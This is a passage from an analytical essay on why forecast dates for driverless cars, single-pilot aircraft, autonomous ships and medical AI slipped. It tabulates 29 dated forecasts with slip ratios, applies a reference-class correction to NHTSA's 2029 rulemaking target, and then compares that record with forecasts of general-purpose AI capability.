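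Waymo or its partners produced much of this research, so a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, is a useful check. Driverless-car companies must report even minor scrapes that human drivers seldom report to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore read the incident reports and counted only those crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By this measure, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

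The advantage was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo's own analysis shows 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right, because they count different crashes and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes.

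Empty cars might explain part of the improvement, but they probably don't explain most of it. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger who could be hurt, though Waymo says it also counts injuries to people outside its cars. Airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes.

Whether safety has been "shown" also depends on who needs convincing. NAMIC, an American insurers' association, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026).

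Before a launch, regulators have to rely on substitutes for such data. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. A regulator can use such a test years before a fleet has covered 275 million miles, if the company lets outsiders check the simulation. Aircraft makers did not give the European researchers such access to their new pilot monitors.

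### Were the rules written?

Missing rules explain a delay only if somebody had a working system and was waiting to use it. Officials have little reason to hurry with rules for a machine that nobody has built, so slow development may have delayed the rules. Applications, refusals and requests for exemptions help to show which delay came first.

Companies can often start without special rules. When Google revealed its road tests in California in 2010, the state had no law on automated vehicles, and the tests were legal because a safety driver could take over. Federal rules also do little to explain Nissan's miss in 2025, because a driverless car with ordinary controls needed no federal permit.

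Differences between state rules explain slow growth better than a late start, because a company can open in one permissive state while it works through the paperwork elsewhere. Michigan, for example, required special licence plates for automated vehicles and Virginia did not. Similarly, the IMO's late code may have held back ocean-going ships, but coastal ships could sail without it.

### The same car in two cities

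If a car carries the public in one city while waiting for permits in another, it evidently works somewhere, so the delay in the second city is not purely technical. Waymo opened in Las Vegas in September 2026, while in London, Popa reported, none of the three necessary approvals was complete. London's delay therefore cannot be explained by saying that driverless taxis do not work yet, though this does not show that London's officials are to blame.

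Waymo's advantage in the insurers' study was about half as large in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the overall result. The margin changes so much between American cities that nobody can assume it will be the same on London's roads. Quartz (2026) also reports that Waymo's record comes from city roads the company had mapped in advance.

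The required level of safety also differs, since American federal law has no equivalent of Britain's test of a careful and competent driver. A car could be safe enough for Las Vegas and still fail the test in London, so a delay there that looked like paperwork would have a partly technical cause.

Whether it is "the same car" also needs checking. Most of Waymo's cars in Las Vegas, Denver and San Diego are Ojai vans with its sixth-generation driving system. Denver and San Diego were the first cities where Ojais made up most of the fleet, so older models drove most of the miles in the safety record. Waymo also decides where to send its engineers and when to apply for a permit, so a missed date may reflect its own priorities. To tell whether officials or the company caused a delay, an investigator would need the date of each application and each request for more information.

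### Was permission available but unused?

Medical AI has the clearest cases of systems that were permitted but little used. English hospitals were slow to buy chest-scan software, and autonomous eye tests at first had no billing code of their own in the United States.

For cars, Agrawal and colleagues list the high price of the technology, insurance and maintenance among the barriers. Empty miles add to the cost. If 48 per cent of a taxi's miles carry no rider, the fare for each mile with a rider has to cover about 1.9 miles of driving. Human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares, but a company with expensive cars has to recover more from each trip.

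Weak demand and high costs can both leave a permit unused, but the signs differ. Idle cars at low fares suggest too few customers, whereas long waiting lists suggest that the company cannot afford to add cars or cannot build them fast enough. More than 100,000 people registered their interest before Waymo opened in Las Vegas, so a lack of curiosity was not the problem there. But registering is free, and people who distrust the technology may never order a second ride. Surveys cited by Agrawal and colleagues found widespread mistrust of automated vehicles.

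### Was the date ever an honest estimate?

People underestimate how long their own work will take even when they have no reason to mislead anyone. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this "planning fallacy" in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). Planners picture the steps of their own project and pay too little attention to how long similar projects took.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to take 34 days and took 55, a ratio of about 1.6. The slip ratio was 1.8 for Google's first self-driving car date and 1.5 for the IMO's first timetable, so honest optimism could produce delays of that size.

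Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, thinks many forecasters know their forecasts are too optimistic. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared forecast and actual costs for 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. The researchers argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, and concluded that promoters deliberately understated costs to get projects approved.

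Their inference has a weakness, which Eliasson and Fosgerau explain in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (2013). Governments tend to build the projects that look cheapest, so they are more likely to build those whose costs were underestimated by accident. The same selection affects forecasts of when a technology will be ready. Investors and journalists prefer the boldest forecasts, so the published dates would be too early on average even if every forecaster were honest.

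Both explanations predict that companies will give earlier dates for driverless cars than researchers will, so the gap between their dates is not evidence for one explanation over the other. Companies have money at stake, which fits Flyvbjerg's explanation. They are also forecasting their own work, and Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's.

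The gap is also less general than it looks. It is widest for forecasts of when the technology would be ready, where the median forecast was for 1.5 years ahead from companies and 5.5 from published studies. But Tesla made four of the six company forecasts in that group, and the other two were for 7 and 20 years ahead. Researchers with nothing to sell also often forecast dates that were too early, though some may have relied on companies' dates. The gap is consistent with ordinary optimism and is weak evidence of deliberate understatement.

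Evidence about a particular speaker is more useful. Musk had publicly forecast that Tesla would reach Level 5 by the end of 2021. According to the California motor vehicle department's notes of a call that March, Tesla staff said he was extrapolating from recent rates of improvement when he spoke about Level 5, and that they could not say whether the company would reach it that year. The notes show that Tesla's staff would not vouch for Musk's date, though they do not prove that he disbelieved it himself. Rolls-Royce's small print similarly shows that its 2020 date was less certain than its head of innovation made it sound.

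### Can an ambitious target speed things up?

Someone who sets an early target may say it was meant to make people work faster, not to be accurate. The history of driverless cars gives this defence some support. In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) then organised races for driverless vehicles. In the first, in 2004, no vehicle got further than eight miles along a desert course of about 142 miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

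Agrawal and colleagues credit the DARPA races with rapid technical progress and growing business interest. Chris Urmson was a leader of Carnegie Mellon University's racing team before he led Google's car project. The army fell far short of its 2015 goal, so the date was a bad forecast, but the goal helped create the industry that now carries passengers.

Unlike a date in a speech, the races had prize money, a fixed course and a day on which everyone could see who had failed. We should credit a target with speeding something up only if we can name what somebody did because of it, such as hiring engineers or drafting rules. The industry's early dates meet this test because they led EASA to prepare its first AI guidance on time.

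A useful target can still mislead anyone who plans around it. Suppose a project would have taken 16 years, and a four-year target cuts that to eight. A city that planned on four years still has to wait four more. Repeated misses may also make people less willing to believe the next date, even if it is a sincere estimate.

### Causes of the missed dates

The table gives the most likely main cause on the forecast date. "Doubtful" marks cases where the public evidence fits another cause about as well.

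| Missed date | Most likely cause | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Google: self-driving cars available before 2017 | System not ready | Fairly sure, though proving safety may have added time |
| Nissan: driverless car on sale by 2025 | System not ready | Fairly sure, since no rival sold one either |
| Tesla: dates due from 2017 to 2021 | System not ready | Fairly sure, but whether the dates were honest estimates is doubtful |
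| Volvo and Uber: automated cars by 2021 | Cost, which led Uber to sell its unit | Doubtful, as the system may not have been ready |
| Britain: fully self-driving cars by 2021 | System not ready and law not written | Fairly sure of both |
| Britain: driverless pilots from spring 2026 | Approvals not complete | Doubtful whether companies or officials were slow |
| Singapore: driverless buses from 2022 | System not ready | Doubtful |
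| Airbus and Cathay Pacific: one pilot in the cruise by 2025 | Safety not shown | Fairly sure, though the law had not changed either |
| Rolls-Royce: remote-controlled ship in commercial use by 2020 | Cost or demand, before the company sold the business | Doubtful |
| Yara Birkeland: autonomous by 2020 | System not ready | Doubtful, as safety may have been hard to show |
| IMO: voluntary code by the end of 2024 | Rules not written | Sure, because the forecast was about the rules |
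| Hinton: AI better than radiologists at the full range of scans by 2021 | System not ready | Fairly sure |
| NHS England: contracts for chest software by the end of 2023 | Slow purchasing after approval | Sure |

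## How to correct a new date using the record

Readers can correct a new date by checking how late similar dates were. The table below lists 29 dates for cars, aircraft, ships and medicine. All are first dates, not revisions, and were given at least a year ahead. The slip ratio is the time an event took divided by the time forecast, and "at least" marks an event that had not happened when last checked. Where only the year of a statement is known, both times are measured from the middle of that year. "Rules" marks a date for a document rather than for a stage in a machine's use.

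| Issuer and year | Event | Kind | Milestone | Due | Outcome | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Self-driving cars commercially available | Target | Availability | Before 2017 | October 2020 | 1.8 |
| Intel, 2012 | Driverless cars on sale | Estimate | Availability | 2022 | Open | At least 1.4 |
| Google, 2014 | Self-driving cars ubiquitous | Estimate | Scale | 2019 | Open | At least 2.3 |
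| Ford, 2015 | Self-driving cars in defined areas, from any company | Estimate | Availability | 2020 | Met | 1.0 or less |
| Continental, 2016 | Level 3 cars for motorways, from any company | Estimate | Availability | 2025 | March 2021 | 0.5 |
| Nissan, 2016 | A driverless Nissan on sale | Target | Availability | 2025 | Open | At least 1.1 |
| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 Honda | Target | Availability | 2020 | March 2021 | 1.05 |
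| Simons and colleagues, 2018 | One vehicle in ten automated | Estimate | Scale | 2022 | Open | At least 1.9 |
| Aurora, 2019 | Self-driving taxis on the road, from any company | Estimate | Availability | 2024 | Met | 0.9 or less |
| Tesla, 2019 | Driverless taxi service | Target | Availability | 2020 | January 2026 | 4.0 |
| Britain, 2017 | Fully self-driving cars on the road | Target | Availability | 2021 | Open | At least 2.2 |
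| Britain, 2022 | Legal framework in operation | Timetable | Rules | 2025 | Open | At least 1.3 |
| Singapore, 2017 | Driverless buses in three districts | Target | Availability | 2022 | Not by September 2025 | At least 1.5 |
| China, 2020 | Level 4 cars in specific settings | Target | Availability | 2025 | August 2022 | 0.4 |
| China, 2020 | Level 3 cars in large-scale production | Target | Scale | 2025 | Missed | Above 1.0 |
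| China, 2020 | Levels 2 and 3 above half of sales | Target | Scale | 2025 | Met by July 2025 | 0.9 or less |
| Japan, 2021 | A Level 4 passenger service | Target | Availability | March 2023 | May 2023 | 1.1 |
| UN, about 2024 | Global rules for automated driving | Timetable | Rules | Mid-2026 | June 2026 | 1.0 |
| Oliver Wyman, 2017 | Single-pilot airliners | Estimate | Availability | 2022 | Open | At least 1.7 |
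| Airbus and Cathay Pacific, 2021 | One pilot in the cruise | Target | Availability | 2025 | Open | At least 1.2 |
| EASA, 2020 | First approval of machine learning | Estimate | Authorisation | 2025 | July 2026 | 1.1 |
| EASA, 2020 | Guidance on Level 1 AI | Timetable | Rules | 2021 | December 2021 | 1.0 |
| EASA, 2020 | Guidance on Level 2 AI | Timetable | Rules | 2022 | Draft, February 2023 | 1.05 |
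| EASA, 2020 | Guidance on Level 3 AI | Timetable | Rules | 2024 | June 2026 | 1.3 |
| Rolls-Royce, 2016 | Remote-controlled ship in commercial use | Target | Availability | 2020 | Abandoned | At least 2.3 |
| Yara and Kongsberg, 2017 | Yara Birkeland sailing autonomously | Target | Availability | 2020 | Not by spring 2024 | At least 1.9 |
| IMO, 2022 | Voluntary code adopted | Timetable | Rules | 2024 | May 2026 | 1.5 |
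| Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists at one task | Estimate | Capability | 2021 | January 2020 | 0.6 |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI better at the full range of scans | Estimate | Capability | 2021 | Not by November 2025 | At least 1.8 |

The table omits most of the 36 company dates that Agrawal and colleagues listed, because carmakers' announcements would otherwise dominate it. Most of those dates passed unmet, so the table probably makes carmakers' forecasts look more accurate than they were. The ratio of 4.0 also makes Tesla's forecasts look more accurate than they were, because it counts only the start of a service. According to Brooks, Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had about 1,300 in December 2026.

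| Who gave the date | Dates | On time | Late | Still open or abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, about their own products | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Companies, about what any company would do | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Governments, about machines in use | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Regulators, about rules and approvals | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Outside experts | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 29 | 8 | 8 | 13 |

Companies did worst when they forecast their own products. Regulators were usually late too, but by less, and none of the rules or approvals they finished took more than about one and a half times as long as forecast. Four of the 16 availability dates and one of the four scale dates came true on time. Chinese carmakers met that scale date with cars that still need a driver. The table has only two dates for capability and one for authorisation, which is too few to draw useful conclusions about those milestones.

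The 29 dates are also not all independent of one another. Four come from one EASA document and three from China. Chris Urmson was responsible for both Google's 2014 date and Aurora's. Most of the car dates depended on solving the same problem, getting software to cope with ordinary streets. There may be about ten independent cases. If three out of ten independent dates were met, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 60 per cent.

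### Studies of technology forecasts in general

Forecasters have a mixed record with other technologies too. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. Technical expertise made little difference. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

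In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges grade the forecasts on a five-point scale and counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was "Okay" or better. About 45 per cent passed, with around 80 per cent passing in computers and communication and below 50 per cent in every other field. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, sees this as a sign of huge overconfidence but allows that they may have meant something weaker.

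In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event came within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years. In a sample of about 300, some 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. The same group later checked 1,055 forecasts and again found that short-term ones did better, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

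Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30 per cent rule to 435 forecasts from 16 documents, all made for at least ten years ahead. Of the 128 about technology, 37 per cent succeeded. In this sample, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead did no worse than those for ten. The forecasting method mattered more than the time span. Across all subjects, forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time, while those from expert panels succeeded 16 per cent of the time.

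*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports by far the best result. Ten senior US Army scientists graded 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, with partial credit allowed. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication scored 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65.

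A newer record covers AI forecasts, though only over single years. State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 57 per cent if partial hits get half credit, and 48 per cent if they get none.

### Why some studies find much better accuracy

Kott and Perconti scored forecasts on capability, counting one as entirely true if a tested prototype existed, if someone was selling the system, or if anyone was using it even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. They chose this rule because armies often put off buying a weapon until they need it. By the same rule, several misses in the autonomy table would probably become successes. Google's car gave a ride with nobody at the wheel in 2015, before its 2017 deadline, and a captain steered a tug around Copenhagen by remote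 control in 2017. Even Britain's 2021 target might pass, since Waymo was already carrying passengers in Phoenix.

A forecaster's score also depends on who grades the forecasts. The programmer Dan Luu gave the futurist Ray Kurzweil a score of 7 per cent, whereas Kurzweil has claimed 78 per cent.

Under the 30 per cent rule, ten of the 29 dates succeed, 15 fail, and four are undecided, either because the event is still pending and the extra time has not run out or because its present state is unclear. The success rate among the 25 decided dates is 40 per cent, close to the 38 and 37 per cent in the general studies. Without the six rulemaking timetables, it is 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent. Forecasters of autonomous machines therefore seem to have done about as badly as other technology forecasters, or slightly worse.

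Fye and colleagues and Mullins both report that forecasts err on the early side as often as on the late side, which still seems to conflict with the table. But Mullins could measure the error only for events that had happened, which was 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. The autonomy table would look just as balanced without its open forecasts, since 8 of the 16 completed events were on time and 8 were late. The 13 open forecasts are all overdue. The expert panels in Mullins's sample show how misleading it can be to leave out open forecasts. The events that came true did so six years earlier than forecast on average, which makes the experts look too cautious, but only 19 of their 58 forecasts had come true.

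*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, gives reasons to doubt that anyone can learn much from such records. Old forecasts are often too vague to score and seldom give a probability, the forecasters had little reason to be accurate, and nobody knows how hard the questions were. The last problem affects the autonomy table too. Ford's correct forecast may have been an easy one, and no poll from 2015 exists to show what an ordinary reader would have guessed.

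### The steps of the correction

Kahneman and Tversky, who described the planning fallacy, proposed correcting for it by starting from the results of similar cases (the reference class) instead of the details of the plan. For dates, the method has four steps.

1. Choose the class before looking at its slip ratios. The cases should match the new date in the event forecast, in how much of the work the issuer controls, and in how far along the work is.
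2. Form the distribution of slip ratios, using a survival curve so that open forecasts count.
3. Multiply the new lead time, from the day of the statement to the date given, by ratios from several points on the curve.
4. Report the chance of being on time and a range of dates.

Choosing the class is the hard part. A narrower class resembles the new case more closely but may contain only a handful of events, so the calculation is worth running with both a narrow class and a broad one.

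### The American standards due by January 2029

On 16 July 2026 the head of NHTSA said that officials aimed to finish federal requirements for automated driving before 20 January 2029, which was 919 days away.

The obvious narrow class is the six rulemaking timetables in the table. Two finished on time. Britain's legal framework is unfinished, so it is counted only up to a ratio of 1.28.

| Slip ratio | Timetables under observation | Finished | Share still unfinished |
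|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| 1.05 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.3 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Half the timetables finished within 1.05 times their planned length. For NHTSA's 919-day timetable, that is 965 days, which ends in early March 2029.

The broad class is all 29 dates, and the same calculation on it gives a median ratio of 1.5. The record of machines is relevant to this rule because the rule depends on solving a technical problem. The agenda entry published by the Office of Management and Budget calls for tests of driving behaviour that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", and those tests still have to be invented.

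| | Six rulemaking timetables | All 29 dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing on time | 33% | 28% |
| Even chance of finishing by | March 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| Three-in-four chance of finishing by | October 2029 | Later than March 2031 |

The choice of class hardly changes the chance of being on time, but it moves the median by more than a year and the slow end by much more. The broad curve cannot give a date for the slow end because it is based only on Tesla beyond a ratio of 1.8, which corresponds to March 2031.

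The narrow class is probably too optimistic, because EASA's guidance and the IMO's code are not binding, while NHTSA must write a rule that can survive a lawsuit. Britain now plans to finish its framework in the second half of 2027, which would give a ratio of up to 1.6 and move the slow end of the narrow range to spring 2030. The broad class is probably too pessimistic, because NHTSA only has to write a rule, not build a car. Weighting the two equally gives about a 30 per cent chance of a final rule by 20 January 2029, an even chance by October 2029 and a three-in-four chance by spring 2030.

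Even 30 per cent may be too high for a rule that NHTSA had not yet proposed when it gave the date. The calculation also leaves out changes of president. New presidents usually freeze unfinished rules when they take office, so a rule that is two months late could end up years late or never appear.

### When the correction goes wrong

Launch dates can stop slipping once a technology matures. Waymo opened in three cities on one day in September 2026, and a planner who had multiplied its predicted time to launch by the ratio for Google's 2012 forecast would have been much too pessimistic. Brooks was also too pessimistic when he ruled out a service like Waymo's in San Francisco before 2032. As late as January 2020, he worried that his predictions had been too optimistic.

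But maturity in one place or at one milestone does not carry over to others. Waymo missed its September date for London and will probably miss its forecast of a million rides a week. The reference class should therefore change when the work changes. Waymo's next American city belongs with its recent American launches, and its first city in a new country belongs with other first launches under unfamiliar rules.

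Revised dates are also hard to correct. They are often more accurate than first dates, though the IMO's second timetable was not. Its third timetable was accurate, and multiplying it by 1.5 would have put the voluntary code more than eight months too late. Correcting a revised date requires a ratio based on other dates revised at a similar stage of work, and the autonomy record has too few of these to give a reliable one. NHTSA's 2029 date is a first date, so it does not yet have this problem.

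People tend to remember the failed forecasts, and a ratio taken only from those will overcorrect. The whole table is less biased than a list of famous failures, but applying even its median ratio of 1.5 would have made some good forecasts worse. It would have moved the forecast date for the UN's rules from mid-2026 to mid-2027, and the date for Japan's first Level 4 service to about nine months after it opened. This is the best reason to report a range, since a range that starts at the announced date allows for that date being met.

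Forecasters may also have already added a margin for delay. Correcting a date that includes one counts the same delay twice, so it helps to check how the issuer chose the date. NHTSA's date is unlikely to include a margin because it is the end of a presidential term, a political deadline set without regard to the amount of work.

### Updating as milestones pass

Time that passes without the event is also evidence about when it will happen. If NHTSA has no final rule by 20 January 2029, the cases that finished on time no longer apply, and the remaining ones form a new curve. In the narrow class, the median moves from March to October 2029. In the broad class, it moves from spring 2030 to some time after March 2031, because most dates in the table that slipped did so by a long way. Many planners instead assume that something overdue must be about to arrive.

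Once a regulator completes a stage, the forecaster can make a new forecast from that point, with a shorter lead time. NHTSA's next important stage is a formal proposal. If it publishes one on 1 July 2027, it will have 569 days left. If the final text then took two years, as it did for the agency's earlier crash-protection rule, it would come in July 2029, more than five months late. By mid-2027, the proposal's publication date will therefore be better evidence than either reference class.

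Only stages of the same rule should restart the count. The transportation secretary announced a national strategy for automated vehicles in September 2026 (Guthrie, 2026, *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built*), but the announcement did not complete any stage of this rule. Related rules can still show how fast the agency works. The department published its brake-pedal proposal in June 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). If NHTSA finishes that rule within a year, two years may be too long an estimate for simple changes. It would be weaker evidence about how long the performance standard will take, because removing a pedal requirement does not take a new kind of test.

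## Whether the record applies to forecasts of AI capability

Driverless cars arrived later than most companies and ministries had said. General-purpose AI, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write, program and do mathematics. Forecasts of its abilities have their own record, and in recent years most forecasters have underestimated its progress. If the median slip ratio of 1.5 applied to general-purpose AI, an ability that a company promised in four years would take six. But only two of the 29 dates in the autonomy table concern capability, and both are Hinton's.

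### A tournament of forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 participants and 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some participants were experts in those fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The institute set all the questions in advance.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the questions had known answers by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four AI questions.

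| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events with a 9 per cent chance sometimes happen, so one surprise proves little. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent tests because all four depended on progress in language models. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Mullins also found that forecasts extending a measured trend did best.

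People who expected fast progress were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was nearly exact on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (forecast 40 per cent, actual 40.7). It was too low on a hacking test (62 against 82) and too high on a test of fixing software bugs (88 against 80.9). They forecast only a year ahead, which is easier than the tournament's three years. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate on these tests than those who expected them later.

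### Mathematics

The olympiad gold was slightly less surprising than the odds suggest. Google and OpenAI each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system. With a harder set of problems, the gold might have come later, though probably not by much. Several AI systems got full marks at the July 2026 olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

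FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. In July 2025 the best model solved 6.3 per cent of them (Wolf 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 per cent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent. In May 2026 traders on the prediction site Manifold saw only a 4 per cent chance of a score of 90 per cent or more by the end of the year (*What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*). Four months later, and 14 months after the 6.3 per cent result, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98 per cent. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the model also solved the last problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it was too easy to measure further progress.

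The first and last scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI revised the tier and cut it from 48 problems to the 43 in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the original 48 problems. This access does not seem to have helped, since Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the OpenAI model solved 25 per cent of the problems the company could see and 55 per cent of the rest.

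A saturated test also does not mean that AI can do all of mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 unsolved problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 per cent), and the other four systems solved none.

The largest error concerns the Millennium Prize problems, famous unsolved problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The solution came in less than two years, compared with the forecast of about 30,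 a slip ratio of about 0.06.

Their forecasts had not been getting more accurate either. Respondents to a 2023 survey, which VentureBeat covered in *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, expected the milestone in 27 years, or about 2050. The expected date had moved back by roughly four years shortly before the event, so a slide rate calculated from the two surveys would have suggested that the milestone was receding. Todd, a writer on AI who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

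### Forecasts that came too early

Some well-known people made the opposite mistake, expecting too much too soon. In 2024 Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that one series of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Taylor graded all three predictions as false or mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*, but warned that striking predictions about the near future usually come from the people who expect the most.

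Two of the forecasts missed by less than their grades imply. The Millennium Prize forecast was about nine months early. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions that September, a year after the later date in Amodei's forecast. Anthropic is only one company and an unusually keen user of AI, so this does not show that his forecast came true for programmers in general.

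*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, is a better test because it gave many numbers at once. Two of the group, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. For example, the scenario predicted that the best model would score 85 per cent on the bug-fixing test by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, events take about 1.5 times as long as forecast (1 ÷ 0.65), and at 75 per cent they take about 1.3 times as long. These ratios are close to the median for autonomous machines, but the scenario was among the boldest of its time.

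Todd judges that company leaders' forecasts were also somewhat too early. Events they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months, a slip ratio between 1 and 3. Companies therefore seem to give early dates for AI, as they do for their other products. The delays were short, though, because the forecasts looked only months ahead. A planner who added several years to such a date would have been much further off than the company.

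### Building, permission and proof

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about two physical technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The forecasters were not simply cautious, since they overestimated how fast companies would build plants and cut their costs even though they underestimated how fast software would improve.

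Cars, aircraft, ships and medical devices have a similar delay because companies have to build or buy equipment. They usually have two more, because companies must also show that the product is safe and get permission from regulators. Waymo took five years to get from its first driverless ride to a public service, and it needs three separate approvals in London. By contrast, OpenAI gave some organisations access to GPT-6 Astra on the day it announced the model and promised it to all its paying subscribers within days. General-purpose AI has reached more than a billion people, largely without a regulator's approval.

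Part of the reason is that most chatbot mistakes do little harm. A user can throw away a bad paragraph and ask for another, so nobody has demanded anything like 275 million miles of evidence before release. This can change if governments decide the most capable models are dangerous. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model...* (2026) describes the current arrangements as a licensing system in practice. Anthropic had the models back on sale after 19 days, a very short delay by the standards of aviation or medicine.

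Whether an AI model needs a regulator's permission depends on how people use it. A language model might help a doctor draft a letter without anyone's approval, but the same model might need a state's permission to renew a prescription, as Doctronic's software did in Utah. A forecast that AI will pass a medical exam therefore belongs with the capability forecasts, which have often predicted dates that were too late, while a forecast that AI will treat patients by itself belongs with the autonomy record, even if the same software does both.

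### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's wider effects will come slowly even where nobody needs a permit. Companies first have to turn a new method into useful products, then people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work before they gain much. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which did little for factories until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around electric motors, a change that took decades. Taylor quotes their expectation that AI's transformative effects will be "slow (on the timescale of decades)".

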